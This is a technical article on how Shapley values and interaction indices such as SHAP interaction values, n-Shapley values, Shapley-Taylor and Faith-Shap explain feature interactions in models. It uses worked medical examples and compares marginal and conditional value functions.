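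Local slopes are misleading when findings can substitute for one another. Suppose the model returns 80 for any two of fever, cough and breathlessness. A patient with all three can lose any one of them and still get 80, so the local effect of each finding is 0. A doctor who saw three zeros could not tell why the predicted risk was high. The Shapley value of each finding is 26.7 when the reference patient has none of them.

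## What can Shapley values not tell the reader about interactions?

For a patient with both fever and cough, compared with a reference patient who has neither, each finding gets 40 of the 80 points in both the AND model and the OR model. In the AND model, fever adds nothing if it comes before cough and 80 points if it comes after. The OR model reverses this. The average over the two orders is 40 in both models, which is also what fever adds in the additive model, whatever the order.

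| Model | Fever adds, if first | Fever adds, if second | Shapley value of fever | Output after removing the fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| OR | 80 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Additive | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A reader could tell the three models apart from what fever adds in each order, but not from the average. If the model returns s for a patient with only one of the two findings, fever adds s when it comes first and 80 − s when it comes second. The average is 40 for every s, while the second difference, 80 − 2s, can be any number.

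The same thing happens with larger groups. Suppose the model returns 80 if a patient has at least k of p findings, and 0 otherwise. In every order in which the findings can be added, the k-th one adds all 80 points, and each finding is equally likely to be the k-th. With five findings, each therefore gets 16 points, whether the model requires one, three or all five. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a formula that covers both extremes, in which a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of all the AND and OR effects it belongs to.

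The Shapley values do differ between the AND model and the OR model if the four combinations are equally common in the background data. Fever and cough each get 30 in the AND model, starting from an average of 20, and 10 in the OR model, starting from an average of 60. But the values are the same for the OR model and an additive model that returns 40 with neither finding, 60 with one and 80 with both, because the additive model's average is also 60 and each finding also gets 10.

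Bordt and von Luxburg show that the problem is general and conclude that nobody can tell from individual Shapley values whether a model consists of separate effects or complex interactions. A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of the dividends, so many different sets of dividends produce the same total. With ten features, the value function has 1,024 values, which the explanation reduces to ten Shapley values and a starting point. For a fixed reference patient, there is always an additive model with the same Shapley values. It starts from the reference patient's output and adds each feature's Shapley value when that feature has the explained patient's value.

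### A positive value for a symptom that lowers the score

Lundberg and Lee used a "sickness score" that is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with exactly one of them and 2 for a patient with both. Fever raises the score by 5 if it is added before cough and lowers it by 3 if it is added after, so its Shapley value for a patient with both is (5 − 3) / 2 = 1. Cough also gets 1. Removing either symptom would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5, but a doctor might read the Shapley values as meaning that each symptom makes the patient a little sicker.

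LIME's coefficient for fever would be 5 − 8q′, where q′ is the share of the kernel weight on copies with a given symptom. The coefficient is also 1 at q′ = 0.5, but as the kernel narrows it approaches −3, which is the effect of fever when the patient already has a cough.

Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to assign credit for the score of 2 to the two symptoms. They report that the answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the other methods they tested. But as in the study of the AND model, symmetry alone leads to the equal split.

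A second task, with 52 people, was more demanding. Three men earned money according to the best score any of them got in a quiz. They got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5. Symmetry does not determine how the first two men should split the money. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, so the second man gets $2 even though the group would have earned the same without him. Lundberg and Lee again report that people's answers agreed more closely with the Shapley values.

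Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the explanations given by people who understand the model. The participants already knew how the score or the prize worked, whereas someone who saw only credits of 1 and 1 would have no reason to expect a 5. The study therefore supports Shapley values as a way of dividing credit, but it did not test whether people can work out what the model does from the credits alone.

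*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much broader result about this kind of inference. It applies to methods whose attributions add up to the prediction minus the average and which treat each term of an additive model separately. Shapley values meet both conditions. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size, many pairs of models have the same attributions but respond in opposite ways to a small change in a feature. This is possible because changes to the model far from the patient can offset the effect of any nearby difference on the attributions. A user who has only the attributions therefore cannot, in general, do better than guess whether raising a feature would raise the output. The theorem assumes continuous features, so it does not strictly cover the sickness score, but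 the failure is the same. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs instead.

Even in a model without interactions, a positive Shapley value doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets a Shapley value of 2. But 2 is the highest possible output, so raising x from 1 lowers the output.

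The other example does involve an interaction. When a model multiplies independent measurements that each average 0, every measurement gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If two measurements are 4 and 0.5, the output is 2 and each gets a Shapley value of 1. But raising the first by one unit adds 0.5 to the output, and raising the second by one unit adds 4.

### Interactions that cancel out

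A feature can also get a Shapley value of 0 while having large effects. The earlier model returns 40 for a patient with exactly one finding and 0 for everyone else. For a patient with both fever and cough, fever adds 40 if it comes first and subtracts 40 if it comes second, and the same is true of cough. Both get a value of 0, although adding or removing either one always changes the output by 40 points. Bordt and von Luxburg note that the same can happen when a feature belongs to several interactions with opposite signs.

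Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, show how this could hide discrimination. They invent an admissions model that gives each applicant a score of g + d − 2gd and admits those with a positive score. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man applying to the same department scores 2 and is admitted. If g and d both average 0 and are uncorrelated, the rejected applicant's Shapley values for gender and department are both 0.

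Near-cancellation also occurred in a small decision tree trained on real data. The tree used the light level and the hour to predict whether an office was occupied. Its average prediction was 0.24. The table shows how the prediction changed from that average for a light level of 320 at hour 10.

| What is known | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 |
| Light | 0.40 |
| Hour | 0.25 |
| Light and hour | 0.01 |

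Light raises the prediction by 0.16 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.24 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is only −0.04. Someone ranking features by the size of their Shapley values would probably consider light unimportant.

### One passenger, two stories

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* from age, sex and ticket class. The model predicted a survival probability of 0.964 for a two-year-old boy in second class. They explained this prediction with LIME, SHAP and Break Down, a method that introduces the features in one chosen order and records how the average prediction changes at each step.

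| Method | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down: sex, class, age | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.81 |
| Break Down: sex, age, class | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| SHAP | −0.09 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 0.41 | −0.03 | −0.16 |

The two Break Down explanations add the features in different orders. When class is added before age, travelling in second class slightly lowers the boy's chances, and his age then raises them by 81 percentage points. When age is added before class, his age raises them by 27 points and his ticket class by another 48. Both explanations are correct for their own order. Age adds about 55 points more when the class is already known, so age and class interact strongly. SHAP averages over all six orders and gives both features positive values, which don't show that the contribution of second class can be negative.

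Gosiewska and Biecek also count the disagreement between LIME and SHAP as evidence of interactions. But all three of LIME's signs are the opposite of SHAP's, which could also happen if LIME's weights referred to the probability of death. The two Break Down rows are better evidence because they come from the same method and differ only in the order of the features.

One remedy is to show how much each feature's contribution varies between orders, which Gosiewska and Biecek do by drawing many random orders and adding error bars. They call this variation the uncertainty of the explanation, but only the order varies, while the model and the passenger stay fixed. For the AND model with background data, fever's bar would run from 20 to 40. With two features, the bar's length is the size of the second difference computed from v. For an additive model, the length would be 0.

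Their other remedy, iBreakDown, looks for pairs of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and can give such a pair a single contribution. For the boy, it gives age and class 53.5 points together. In both Break Down explanations, the two add about 75 points once sex is known. So the joint contribution also seems to depend on the order in which features are introduced, presumably because iBreakDown introduced the pair before sex.

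Xu and colleagues found a similarly puzzling explanation for a day with high predicted bicycle rentals. SHAP gave winter a positive value and medium temperature a negative one. Grouping these two features with humidity made the explanation easier to understand, because together they described a day that was dry and warm for winter.

### Measuring what the Shapley values leave out

Shapley residuals quantify the information that Shapley values lose. Kumar and colleagues represent the coalitions as the corners of a cube, or of a square when there are only two features. Each edge joins two coalitions that differ by one feature and is labelled with the change in v when that feature is added. If adding fever changes v by the same amount whichever features are already present, its Shapley value describes its contribution completely. The residual measures how far fever is from meeting this condition.

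To compute the residual for fever, they keep the changes along the edges where fever is added and set the others to 0. They then use least squares to find a new value function whose changes are as close as possible to these. The new function's total change from no features to all of them is fever's Shapley value. The residual is the list of remaining errors, one per edge.

In the AND model with a reference patient who has neither finding, the calculation goes as follows.

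| Edge | Change to match | Closest fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever joins no findings | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Fever joins cough | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Cough joins no findings | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Cough joins fever | 0 | 20 | −20 |

The fit rises by 20 + 20 = 40 points, which is fever's Shapley value. With two features, the magnitude of the error on every edge is a quarter of that of the second difference. For the OR model, the errors are also 20 in magnitude but have the opposite signs, and for the additive model they are all 0. The length of the residual therefore distinguishes the additive model from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish AND from OR. Kumar and colleagues use a rescaled version of this length in their experiments.

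Residuals can also help show which features interact. Kumar and colleagues compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ for an input of (1, 1, 1), where the features are independent and average 0. Both models give every feature a Shapley value of 1. All the residuals are 0 in the first model, but x₂ and x₃ have nonzero residuals in the second. The residual for a group is the sum of its members' residuals, and for x₂ and x₃ together it is 0, so they interact only with each other.

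A residual of 0 does not prove that the model is additive. If the background patients come from the respiratory ward, where everyone coughs, the cough never changes v, so both residuals are 0 for the AND model. Calculating residuals also requires the value of every coalition, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues did not test residuals with users and warn that practitioners may find them hard to interpret.

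### When an additive summary is enough

Any method that reports one number per feature must give the same explanation for many different models. This loss of information may be acceptable if the model is close to additive. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that when a model is a sum of one curve per feature, Shapley values computed with background data recover those curves exactly, apart from a constant shift, even if the features are correlated. In a test on travel data, the values from the standard SHAP software lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

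Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, studied the version of SHAP that uses the expected output given the known features. They proved that it can answer every question about which of a set of candidate models is the true one if and only if none of the candidates contains interactions. As a practical check, they propose training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the complex model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, users can generally trust the SHAP values. They note that additive models, sometimes with pairs of features included, are often good enough for tabular data, but they found a large gap between additive and complex models when classifying images of birds.

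Reproducing the predictions is the safer test, because a model can contain interactions that don't improve its accuracy. Bordt and von Luxburg found that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar past cases, tended to be less accurate than additive models but had very high degrees of interaction.

It is less clear how often fitted models are close to additive. Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 5,600 predictions from four kinds of model on 28 datasets. They report that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts they list for each dataset come to only 36% overall and 51% for random forests. The method also reported interactions in 15% of the explanations for boosted trees with a single split each, which cannot combine features. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data. Converting the output to probabilities may be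 another cause, since such models usually add up log-odds, and the features' effects are no longer additive after the conversion.

In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, about half of the pairs of features with similar Shapley values played different roles. An additive model that fits well on average may also fail for the patient who needs an explanation. If fever and cough occur independently, each in 5% of patients, the best additive approximation of the AND model has a typical (root-mean-square) error of only 3.8 points, but it is wrong by 72 points for a patient with both findings.

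## How can an interaction be given a number of its own?

An explanation can report the joint effect of two findings separately instead of splitting it between them. When there are only two features, the second difference of the value function measures this effect. In the running example it is 20 points, which the explanation can report alongside the 20 points that each finding adds by itself. With more features, a pair has one second difference for each coalition of the other features, and these values can differ.

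Suppose the model returns 80 for a patient with at least two of fever, cough and breathlessness, and 0 otherwise, and the reference patient has none of these symptoms. Without breathlessness, fever and cough raise the output only together, so their second difference is 80 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 80. With breathlessness, either one is enough to raise the output, so their second difference is 80 − 80 − 80 + 0 = −80.

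### Averaging the second differences

The Shapley interaction index averages over these coalitions. Guillermo Owen proposed it for pairs of players in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999. For features i and j it is

I(i, j) = Σ [|S|! · (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)!] · [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain neither i nor j. The weights come from a random order of arrival, as they do for Shapley values, except that i and j now arrive together as a single player. The second difference is taken at whatever coalition is already there.

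The index also equals the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other feature goes from always absent to always present. In the running example, fever adds 20 points if the cough is unknown and 40 if it is known, so the index is 20.

In the model that needs any two of three findings, breathlessness comes before the pair in half the orders and after it in the other half. The index is therefore (80 − 80) / 2 = 0 for fever and cough, and likewise for the other two pairs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, point out this result for majority votes and call it unexpected, since the model depends entirely on combinations. An index of 0 can mean that two features never interact, or that they interact in opposite ways depending on which other features are present.

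### SHAP interaction values

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues arranged the pairwise indices in a matrix, whose entries they call SHAP interaction values. Each pair's index is split equally between two cells, one on either side of the diagonal. Each feature's diagonal cell is its Shapley value minus the sum of the other entries in its row. For the running example with background data, the matrix is as follows.

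| | Fever | Cough | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Cough | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Each row adds up to one feature's Shapley value, and all four cells add up to the 60 points between the average and the prediction. The two off-diagonal cells split the interaction equally, so reading one of them as the whole interaction underestimates it by half.

The matrix distinguishes several models that have the same Shapley values. The additive model in the next table returns 40 with neither finding, 60 with one and 80 with both.

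| Model | Compared with | Shapley value of each finding | Diagonal cells | Off-diagonal cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Background data | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Additive | Background data | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sickness score | Patient with neither | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 40 for exactly one finding | Patient with neither | 0 | 40 | −40 |

In the sickness score, each symptom alone adds 5 points, and the interaction between them subtracts 8. A doctor could work out all four outputs from this matrix, but not from the two Shapley values of 1. The matrix is enough for any model with two features, provided the doctor also knows the starting value and the reference patient has neither feature.

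With three features, this method can fail to distinguish an interaction from additive effects. The model that needs any two of three findings has 26.7 in every diagonal cell and 0 in all the others, the same values as an additive model in which each finding adds 26.7 points.

On real data, the matrix can reveal patterns that single-feature values obscure. In the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues, being male always raised the predicted risk, but the interaction values between age and sex showed that the gap in predicted risk between men and women changed with age and was largest at about 60. In their model of chronic kidney disease, a high white blood cell count increased the risk that the model attached to high blood urea nitrogen, a marker of poor kidney function. These patterns describe what the models learned, and other evidence is needed to support the causes the researchers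 suggested, which were heart disease in men and inflammation in the kidneys.

### Reading the sign

The index is positive if, on average, each feature adds more to the output when the other is present, and negative if it adds less. Whether the two features reinforce each other or overlap depends on the direction of their separate effects.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives examples from a language model that rates film reviews. "Never" and "forgot" each lower the rating, but in "I have Never forgot this movie" the pair has an interaction score of 0.818, because together the words are praise. "Appalling" and "waste" also have a positive score, 0.357, in a review that the model rates as negative. The likely reason is that their meanings overlap, as with "bad" and "awful" earlier.

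Dhamdhere and colleagues saw the same pattern in a random forest for house prices. When the predicted price was below average, the separate effects were negative and the interactions between influential features were mostly positive. They think the features substitute for each other because they are correlated.

### Where does a three-way effect go?

An explanation of order n assigns a number to every group of up to n features. If the model contains a three-way effect but the explanation stops at pairs, that effect has to be included in the numbers for the pairs, the single features or both.

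Four requirements determine the Shapley value for single features: efficiency (the values add up to the total), symmetry, linearity and a value of 0 for features that do nothing. Once pairs also get numbers, many different indices meet all four. The Shapley interaction index fails efficiency, because the Shapley values already add up to the total and any further numbers overshoot it. Three later indices restore efficiency, and each keeps a different additional property.

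*n-Shapley values*, also known as k-SII, keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups in the explanation and adjust the values of smaller groups. Bordt and von Luxburg define them one order at a time, starting from ordinary Shapley values. At order 2, each pair gets its index, and each feature loses half of the index of every pair it belongs to. These values equal SHAP interaction values with the two cells for each pair added together. At order 3, each triple gets its index, each pair within the triple loses half of that index, and each single feature within it gains a sixth of that index.

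In an explanation of order 2, the *Shapley-Taylor index* gives each feature only what it adds to the empty coalition and assigns everything else to the pairs. To find a pair's share, Dhamdhere and colleagues average its second difference over all orderings of the features, each time taking the difference at the coalition of features that come before both members of the pair. With three features, the third comes before both in a third of the orderings, so the second difference without it counts twice as much as the one with it.

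Shapley values are the best fit in a regression weighted by the Shapley kernel, and *Faith-Shap* extends that regression to interactions. Tsai and colleagues add product terms up to the chosen order and require the fit to be exact for the empty and full coalitions. They prove that no other index from such a fit meets all four requirements.

### Three findings that are all necessary

Suppose a model returns 1 if a patient has fever, cough and breathlessness, and 0 otherwise. The reference patient has none of these symptoms, and the explanation may use only single features and pairs of features.

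For any pair of findings, the second difference is 0 when the third finding is absent and 1 when it is present. The Shapley-Taylor index weights these cases 2/3 and 1/3, so each pair gets 1/3. A single finding gets 0 because it adds nothing to the empty coalition, so the three pairs together account for the whole payoff.

n-Shapley values weight the two cases equally, so each pair gets 1/2. Each finding gets its Shapley value of 1/3 minus half the index of each of its two pairs, which is 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6. The total is 3 × 1/2 − 3 × 1/6 = 1.

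Faith-Shap gets the same numbers by fitting a surrogate to the model. Let a be the number for each finding and b the number for each pair. The surrogate must match the model exactly on the full coalition, so 3a + 3b = 1. The model returns 0 for one or two findings, while the surrogate returns a for one and 2a + b for two. These six coalitions have equal weights under the Shapley kernel, so the fit minimises a² + (2a + b)². Substituting b = 1/3 − a gives a² + (a + 1/3)², which is smallest at a = −1/6, so b = 1/2.

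| Findings kept | Model | Shapley-Taylor | n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No finding ever lowers this model's output, but a doctor who saw −1/6 beside "fever" would probably conclude that a fever on its own is a good sign. Each pair of findings gets 1/2 although two findings alone produce nothing, and the negative values for single findings correct for part of that excess.

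The Shapley-Taylor index avoids this misreading, but readers could wrongly conclude from it that any two of the findings produce a third of the payoff. Its total squared error over the eight coalitions in the table is also larger, at 1/3 compared with 1/6 for the other two indices.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object to the negative singles with an example in which each feature also has an effect of its own. Suppose each finding adds 10 points and all three together add another 90. The Shapley-Taylor index gives 10 to each finding and 30 to each pair. Order-2 n-Shapley values give 45 to each pair and 10 − 90/6 = −5 to each finding, so a finding that always raises the risk gets a negative number. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print a correction of a third of the three-way effect, but their own formula gives a sixth.)

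A reader can recover a finding's Shapley value from either explanation by adding half of each of its pairs' numbers to its own number. The sum is −1/6 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/3 in one explanation and 0 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 in the other. A finding's own number makes sense only together with the numbers for its pairs.

### What each index can tell apart

Repeating the calculation for models that require fewer findings shows what is lost when interactions are limited to two features. Each finding has a Shapley value of 1/3 in every row.

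| Findings required | Shapley-Taylor: single | Shapley-Taylor: pair | n-Shapley and Faith-Shap: single | n-Shapley and Faith-Shap: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 | −2/3 | 5/6 | −1/2 |
| Any two of three | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |

The Shapley-Taylor index gives the same explanation for "any two" and "all three". The other two indices distinguish these models, but their explanation of "any two" contains no interactions.

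With three features, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap always agree at order 2. They differ when a necessary group has four or more members. If four findings are all required, n-Shapley values give −1/4 to each finding and 1/3 to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives −1/5 and 3/10. If ten are required, n-Shapley values give each finding −0.40, while Faith-Shap gives −0.15.

Owen's multilinear extension explains the differences between the three indices. Suppose each finding keeps the patient's value with probability t. The expected second difference of a pair then depends on t, and each index averages it over t from 0 to 1. The Shapley interaction index, and so n-Shapley values, weights every t equally. The Shapley-Taylor index uses weights of 2(1 − t), which are largest when few findings keep the patient's value. Faith-Shap uses 6t(1 − t), which is largest when about half do. When p findings are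 all necessary, the expected second difference is tᵖ⁻², and the three indices give each pair 1/(p − 1), 2/(p(p − 1)) and 6/(p(p + 1)) respectively.

Tsai and colleagues' main criticism of the Shapley-Taylor index is that it emphasizes small coalitions. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair in the team reduces output by 0.1 units because they cooperate poorly. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 0, because nobody can do the task alone, and gives each pair +0.1, as if people worked better together. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the example. These order-2 Faith-Shap values approximate the output of teams of two or more well, but they give 0.95 for someone working alone, whose actual output is 0.

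The Shapley-Taylor index measures what a finding does by itself, compared with the reference. Faith-Shap is better for estimating the output for other combinations by adding up the numbers. When three findings are all necessary, including the triple is better than using either index without it. Every index then gives the triple 1 and all the singles and pairs 0.

### When the explanation is exact

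Bordt and von Luxburg prove a general version of this last result. If a model is a sum of terms that each depend on at most n features, then n-Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap of order n give the same explanation, which reproduces those terms exactly. For n = 1, this is the earlier result that Shapley values recover the curves of an additive model.

The theorem holds if the value function v fills in absent features from background data, even when the features are correlated. The background data can be a single reference patient. If v is instead the expected output given the known features, the theorem assumes that the features are independent, and Bordt and von Luxburg show that it can fail otherwise.

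The indices agree because such a model has no dividends for groups larger than n, so there are none to divide among smaller groups. Each group's number is its dividend.

The recovered terms still depend on the value function. In the AND model, the pair gets 20 points when the value function uses the background data and 80 when it uses a reference patient who has neither finding, and both explanations are exact.

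A user rarely knows in advance how large n must be. They can check by raising the order and seeing whether the explanation changes, since n-Shapley values of a higher order differ from the lower ones only if the model contains larger interactions. In one income-prediction task, a random forest's predictions depended on interactions among many features at once, so an explanation limited to single features and pairs would have had to fold many larger interactions into those terms.

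### The same number for opposite reasons

Even an exact explanation can leave the interaction score ambiguous. Two patients illustrate this with the earlier background data, in which all four combinations of fever and cough are equally common. The first has both findings, and the OR model predicts her risk. The second has a fever but no cough, and the AND model predicts the risk.

| What is known | OR, both findings present | AND, fever present and cough absent |
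|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 20 |
| Fever status | 80 | 40 |
| Cough status | 80 | 0 |
| Both | 80 | 0 |
| **Second difference** | **−20** | **−20** |

The cough makes the fever unnecessary for the first patient, while the absence of a cough stops the fever from having any effect for the second. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* identifies this ambiguity and proposes labels to resolve it. A doctor would want to tell the cases apart, because treating the first patient's cough would not help while the fever lasted, and developing a cough would raise the second patient's predicted risk from 0 to 80.

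The rest of the matrix can settle the question here. The diagonal entry for fever is 20 in both cases. The entry for cough is 20 in the OR model, where the cough, like the fever, raises the risk, and −20 in the AND model, where the absence of a cough lowers it. A chart that lists only the strongest interactions would omit these diagonal entries.

### Keeping the list short

The number of groups grows so quickly that a complete explanation soon becomes unreadable. iSHAP, the method that Xu and colleagues used for the bicycle rentals, instead puts every feature into exactly one group and gives each group one number. It looks for the grouping that minimises

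(prediction − sum of v over the groups)² + λ · (number of pairs that share a group)

after shifting v so that it starts at 0. The first part penalises groupings that separate features with a joint effect, and λ sets the price of putting them together. In the running example, fever and cough have shifted values of 20 each, and 60 together. Keeping them apart leaves an error of (60 − 40)² = 400, so iSHAP joins them if λ is below 400. The group then gets 60 points, 20 of which are interaction.

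Testing every possible grouping would take too long, so iSHAP samples coalitions and uses a t-test to check whether each pair of features has an average second difference that is nonzero. It links the two features in each pair that passes, and considers only groups whose members are connected by a chain of links. It then treats the chosen groups as players and calculates their Shapley values.

Xu and colleagues applied this to a random forest trained on 1,540 patients in hospital with Covid-19. The model correctly predicted survival for a 55-year-old patient with hypertension and diabetes. Ordinary SHAP gave hypertension a positive value of 7.1 percentage points, which is odd for a known risk factor. The full list of n-Shapley values gave +7.8 points to the pair of age and hypertension, but −9.0 points to the group of age, hypertension, diabetes and race. Xu and colleagues count 2,516 values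 in this list, although the nine features in their table can form only 511 groups.

iSHAP reduced the explanation to six groups. Age, hypertension and diabetes together received 28.8 points, of which 18.6 were interaction. Xu and colleagues explain that the two illnesses lower the predicted chance of survival less in a 55-year-old than in the mostly older patients in the data. That is a plausible account and much easier to take in than hundreds of numbers. But the group's score alone doesn't say which members interact, or whether the model would have predicted survival without the diabetes.

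Each feature can also belong to only one group. If age interacts separately with diabetes and with blood pressure, the explanation must either group all three or omit one of the interactions. Xu and colleagues plan to allow overlapping groups. The t-test can also miss interactions whose positive and negative effects average to zero. In the model that needs any two of three findings, every second difference is 80 or −80, depending on whether the sampled coalition includes the third finding. If half the coalitions include it, the average is 0 and no pair passes the test.

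### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have recently questioned whether a pair of features should have a single, symmetric number. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, measure how much one feature changes the attribution of another. They keep feature i present, treat its attribution as the payoff of a game among the other features, and calculate the Shapley value of feature j in that game. The values for all j, plus i's attribution when it is the only feature present, add up to i's original attribution.

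If the original attribution is a Shapley value, the two directions are equal, and each is half of the Shapley-Taylor index. For fever and cough, this reproduces the matrix of 20s and 10s. The directions can differ for other attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight line from the reference input to the actual one. For the model x₁ + x₁x₂² and a reference of 0, integrated gradients assigns one third of the interaction to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, because the output is more sensitive to x₂.

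In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) also reject the equal split. They ask how much each feature contributes to a change from one input to another, such as from a rejected loan application to a successful one. Their method divides the change in each feature into small steps, treats every step as a player, and shares out the joint effect according to how it builds up over the steps. With very fine steps, it also gives one third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂ for x₁x₂². On a German credit dataset, it ranked the features differently than the equal split did in 12.3% of cases.

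This idea suits measurements such as cholesterol, which can take intermediate values. Yes-or-no findings can't, so Belahcen and Mussard suggest interpolating between the model's outputs for these features. For fever and cough in the AND model, this again gives an equal split.

*IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) scores each pair by the non-additive change in the predictions when both features are removed together. It names SHAP interaction values as the natural benchmark for this score but leaves the comparison for future work.

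Other researchers keep the existing indices and try to make them faster to compute or more widely applicable. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) speeds up the calculations, as does *TT-FSI* (2026) for Faith-Shap. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) extends n-Shapley values to value functions based on causal assumptions, so a pair's score can describe the effects of intervening on the features.

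## What changes when the findings usually occur together in the data?

In the running example, fever and cough occur independently, but symptoms of the same illness rarely do. Suppose instead that half the patients have both findings and half have neither. The model is still the AND model, and the patient whose prediction is being explained has both findings.

### Three ways to fill in an absent finding

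The features in a coalition S keep patient x's values. The three common value functions differ in where the other features' values come from.

- Reference patient: v(S) = f(x on S, r elsewhere), where r is one fixed patient.
- Marginal: v(S) = the average of f(x on S, x′ elsewhere) over all background patients x′.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X = x on S], the average of f(x′) over only those background patients x′ who match x on S.

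Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

Suppose only the fever is known. Marginal filling keeps the fever and takes the cough value from a random background patient. Half of these patients cough, so the average output is 40. Conditional filling takes it only from patients with a fever, all of whom cough, so the average output is 80.

| What is known | Reference patient with neither finding | Marginal | Conditional |
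|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Fever | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Cough | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Both findings | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **Shapley value of each finding** | **40** | **20** | **20** |
| **Second difference** | **80** | **40** | **−40** |

The marginal and conditional Shapley values are equal because both methods start from the average of 40 and treat the two findings alike, so each finding gets 20 of the remaining 40 points. But with marginal filling, fever adds nothing if it comes first and 40 points if it comes second. With conditional filling, it adds 40 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, because the cough already implies a fever. An interaction index would therefore show that the findings reinforce each other under marginal filling and overlap under conditional filling.

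The minus sign comes from the data and means that the second finding is redundant as information, although the model needs both. With weaker correlation, the conditional second difference mixes this redundancy with the model's interaction. If each finding occurs in half the patients and a share p of patients has both, the conditional difference equals 80 − 240p and the marginal one equals 80p. The conditional difference is 20 when the findings are independent (p = ¼) and −28 in the earlier hospital example, where 45% of patients had both. It is 0 at p = ⅓, where the correlation is also ⅓, so someone relying on it would find no interaction even though the model consists entirely of one.

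Marginal filling amounts to using each background patient as the reference in turn and averaging the results. Half of them have neither finding and give Shapley values of 40 and a second difference of 80. The other half match the patient being explained and give zero for both. The averages are 20 and 40, as in the table.

This works only if all the missing values come from the same background patient. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the same half-and-half data to show what happens when a program draws each feature separately. On the scale of the running example, the average output is then 20 instead of 40. Drawing the findings separately makes them independent, so each gets 30 points, as in the earlier independent case.

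### Patients who do not exist

To calculate the value for fever alone, marginal filling runs the model on records with a fever and no cough, a combination nobody in the data has. Aas, Jullum and Løland argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2021) that such unrealistic inputs can make Shapley values very misleading, even for a simple linear model. Using a reference patient with neither finding has the same problem, because the model still has to evaluate a patient with only a fever. For images, Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that a black reference image produces unrealistic mixtures of black and original pixels.

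LIME has the same problem. It draws each finding separately, so half of the altered copies would have exactly one of the two. LIME doesn't use the correlation between them, so with two columns and the default kernel, fever and cough would again get 49 points each.

The imaginary patients matter because the training data contain no information about them. An AND model, an OR model, an additive model and a model that returns 80 for any patient with a fever all make the same predictions for everyone in this hospital, so a training algorithm could produce any of the four. The explanations for the patient with both findings would be as follows.

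| Model | Marginal: fever, cough | Marginal second difference | Conditional: fever, cough | Conditional second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 20, 20 | 40 | 20, 20 | −40 |
| OR | 20, 20 | −40 | 20, 20 | −40 |
| Additive | 20, 20 | 0 | 20, 20 | −40 |
| Fever only | 40, 0 | 0 | 20, 20 | −40 |

The marginal second differences correctly identify which of the first three models is in use, but training may have produced that model rather than another by accident. The conditional explanation is the same in every row, since it depends only on the model's outputs for patients who exist. This can be defended while the models treat every real patient identically, but not once the patients change. If a new virus caused fever without a cough, the AND model would return 0 for those patients and the OR model would return 80, and the conditional explanations would not have shown this difference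 beforehand.

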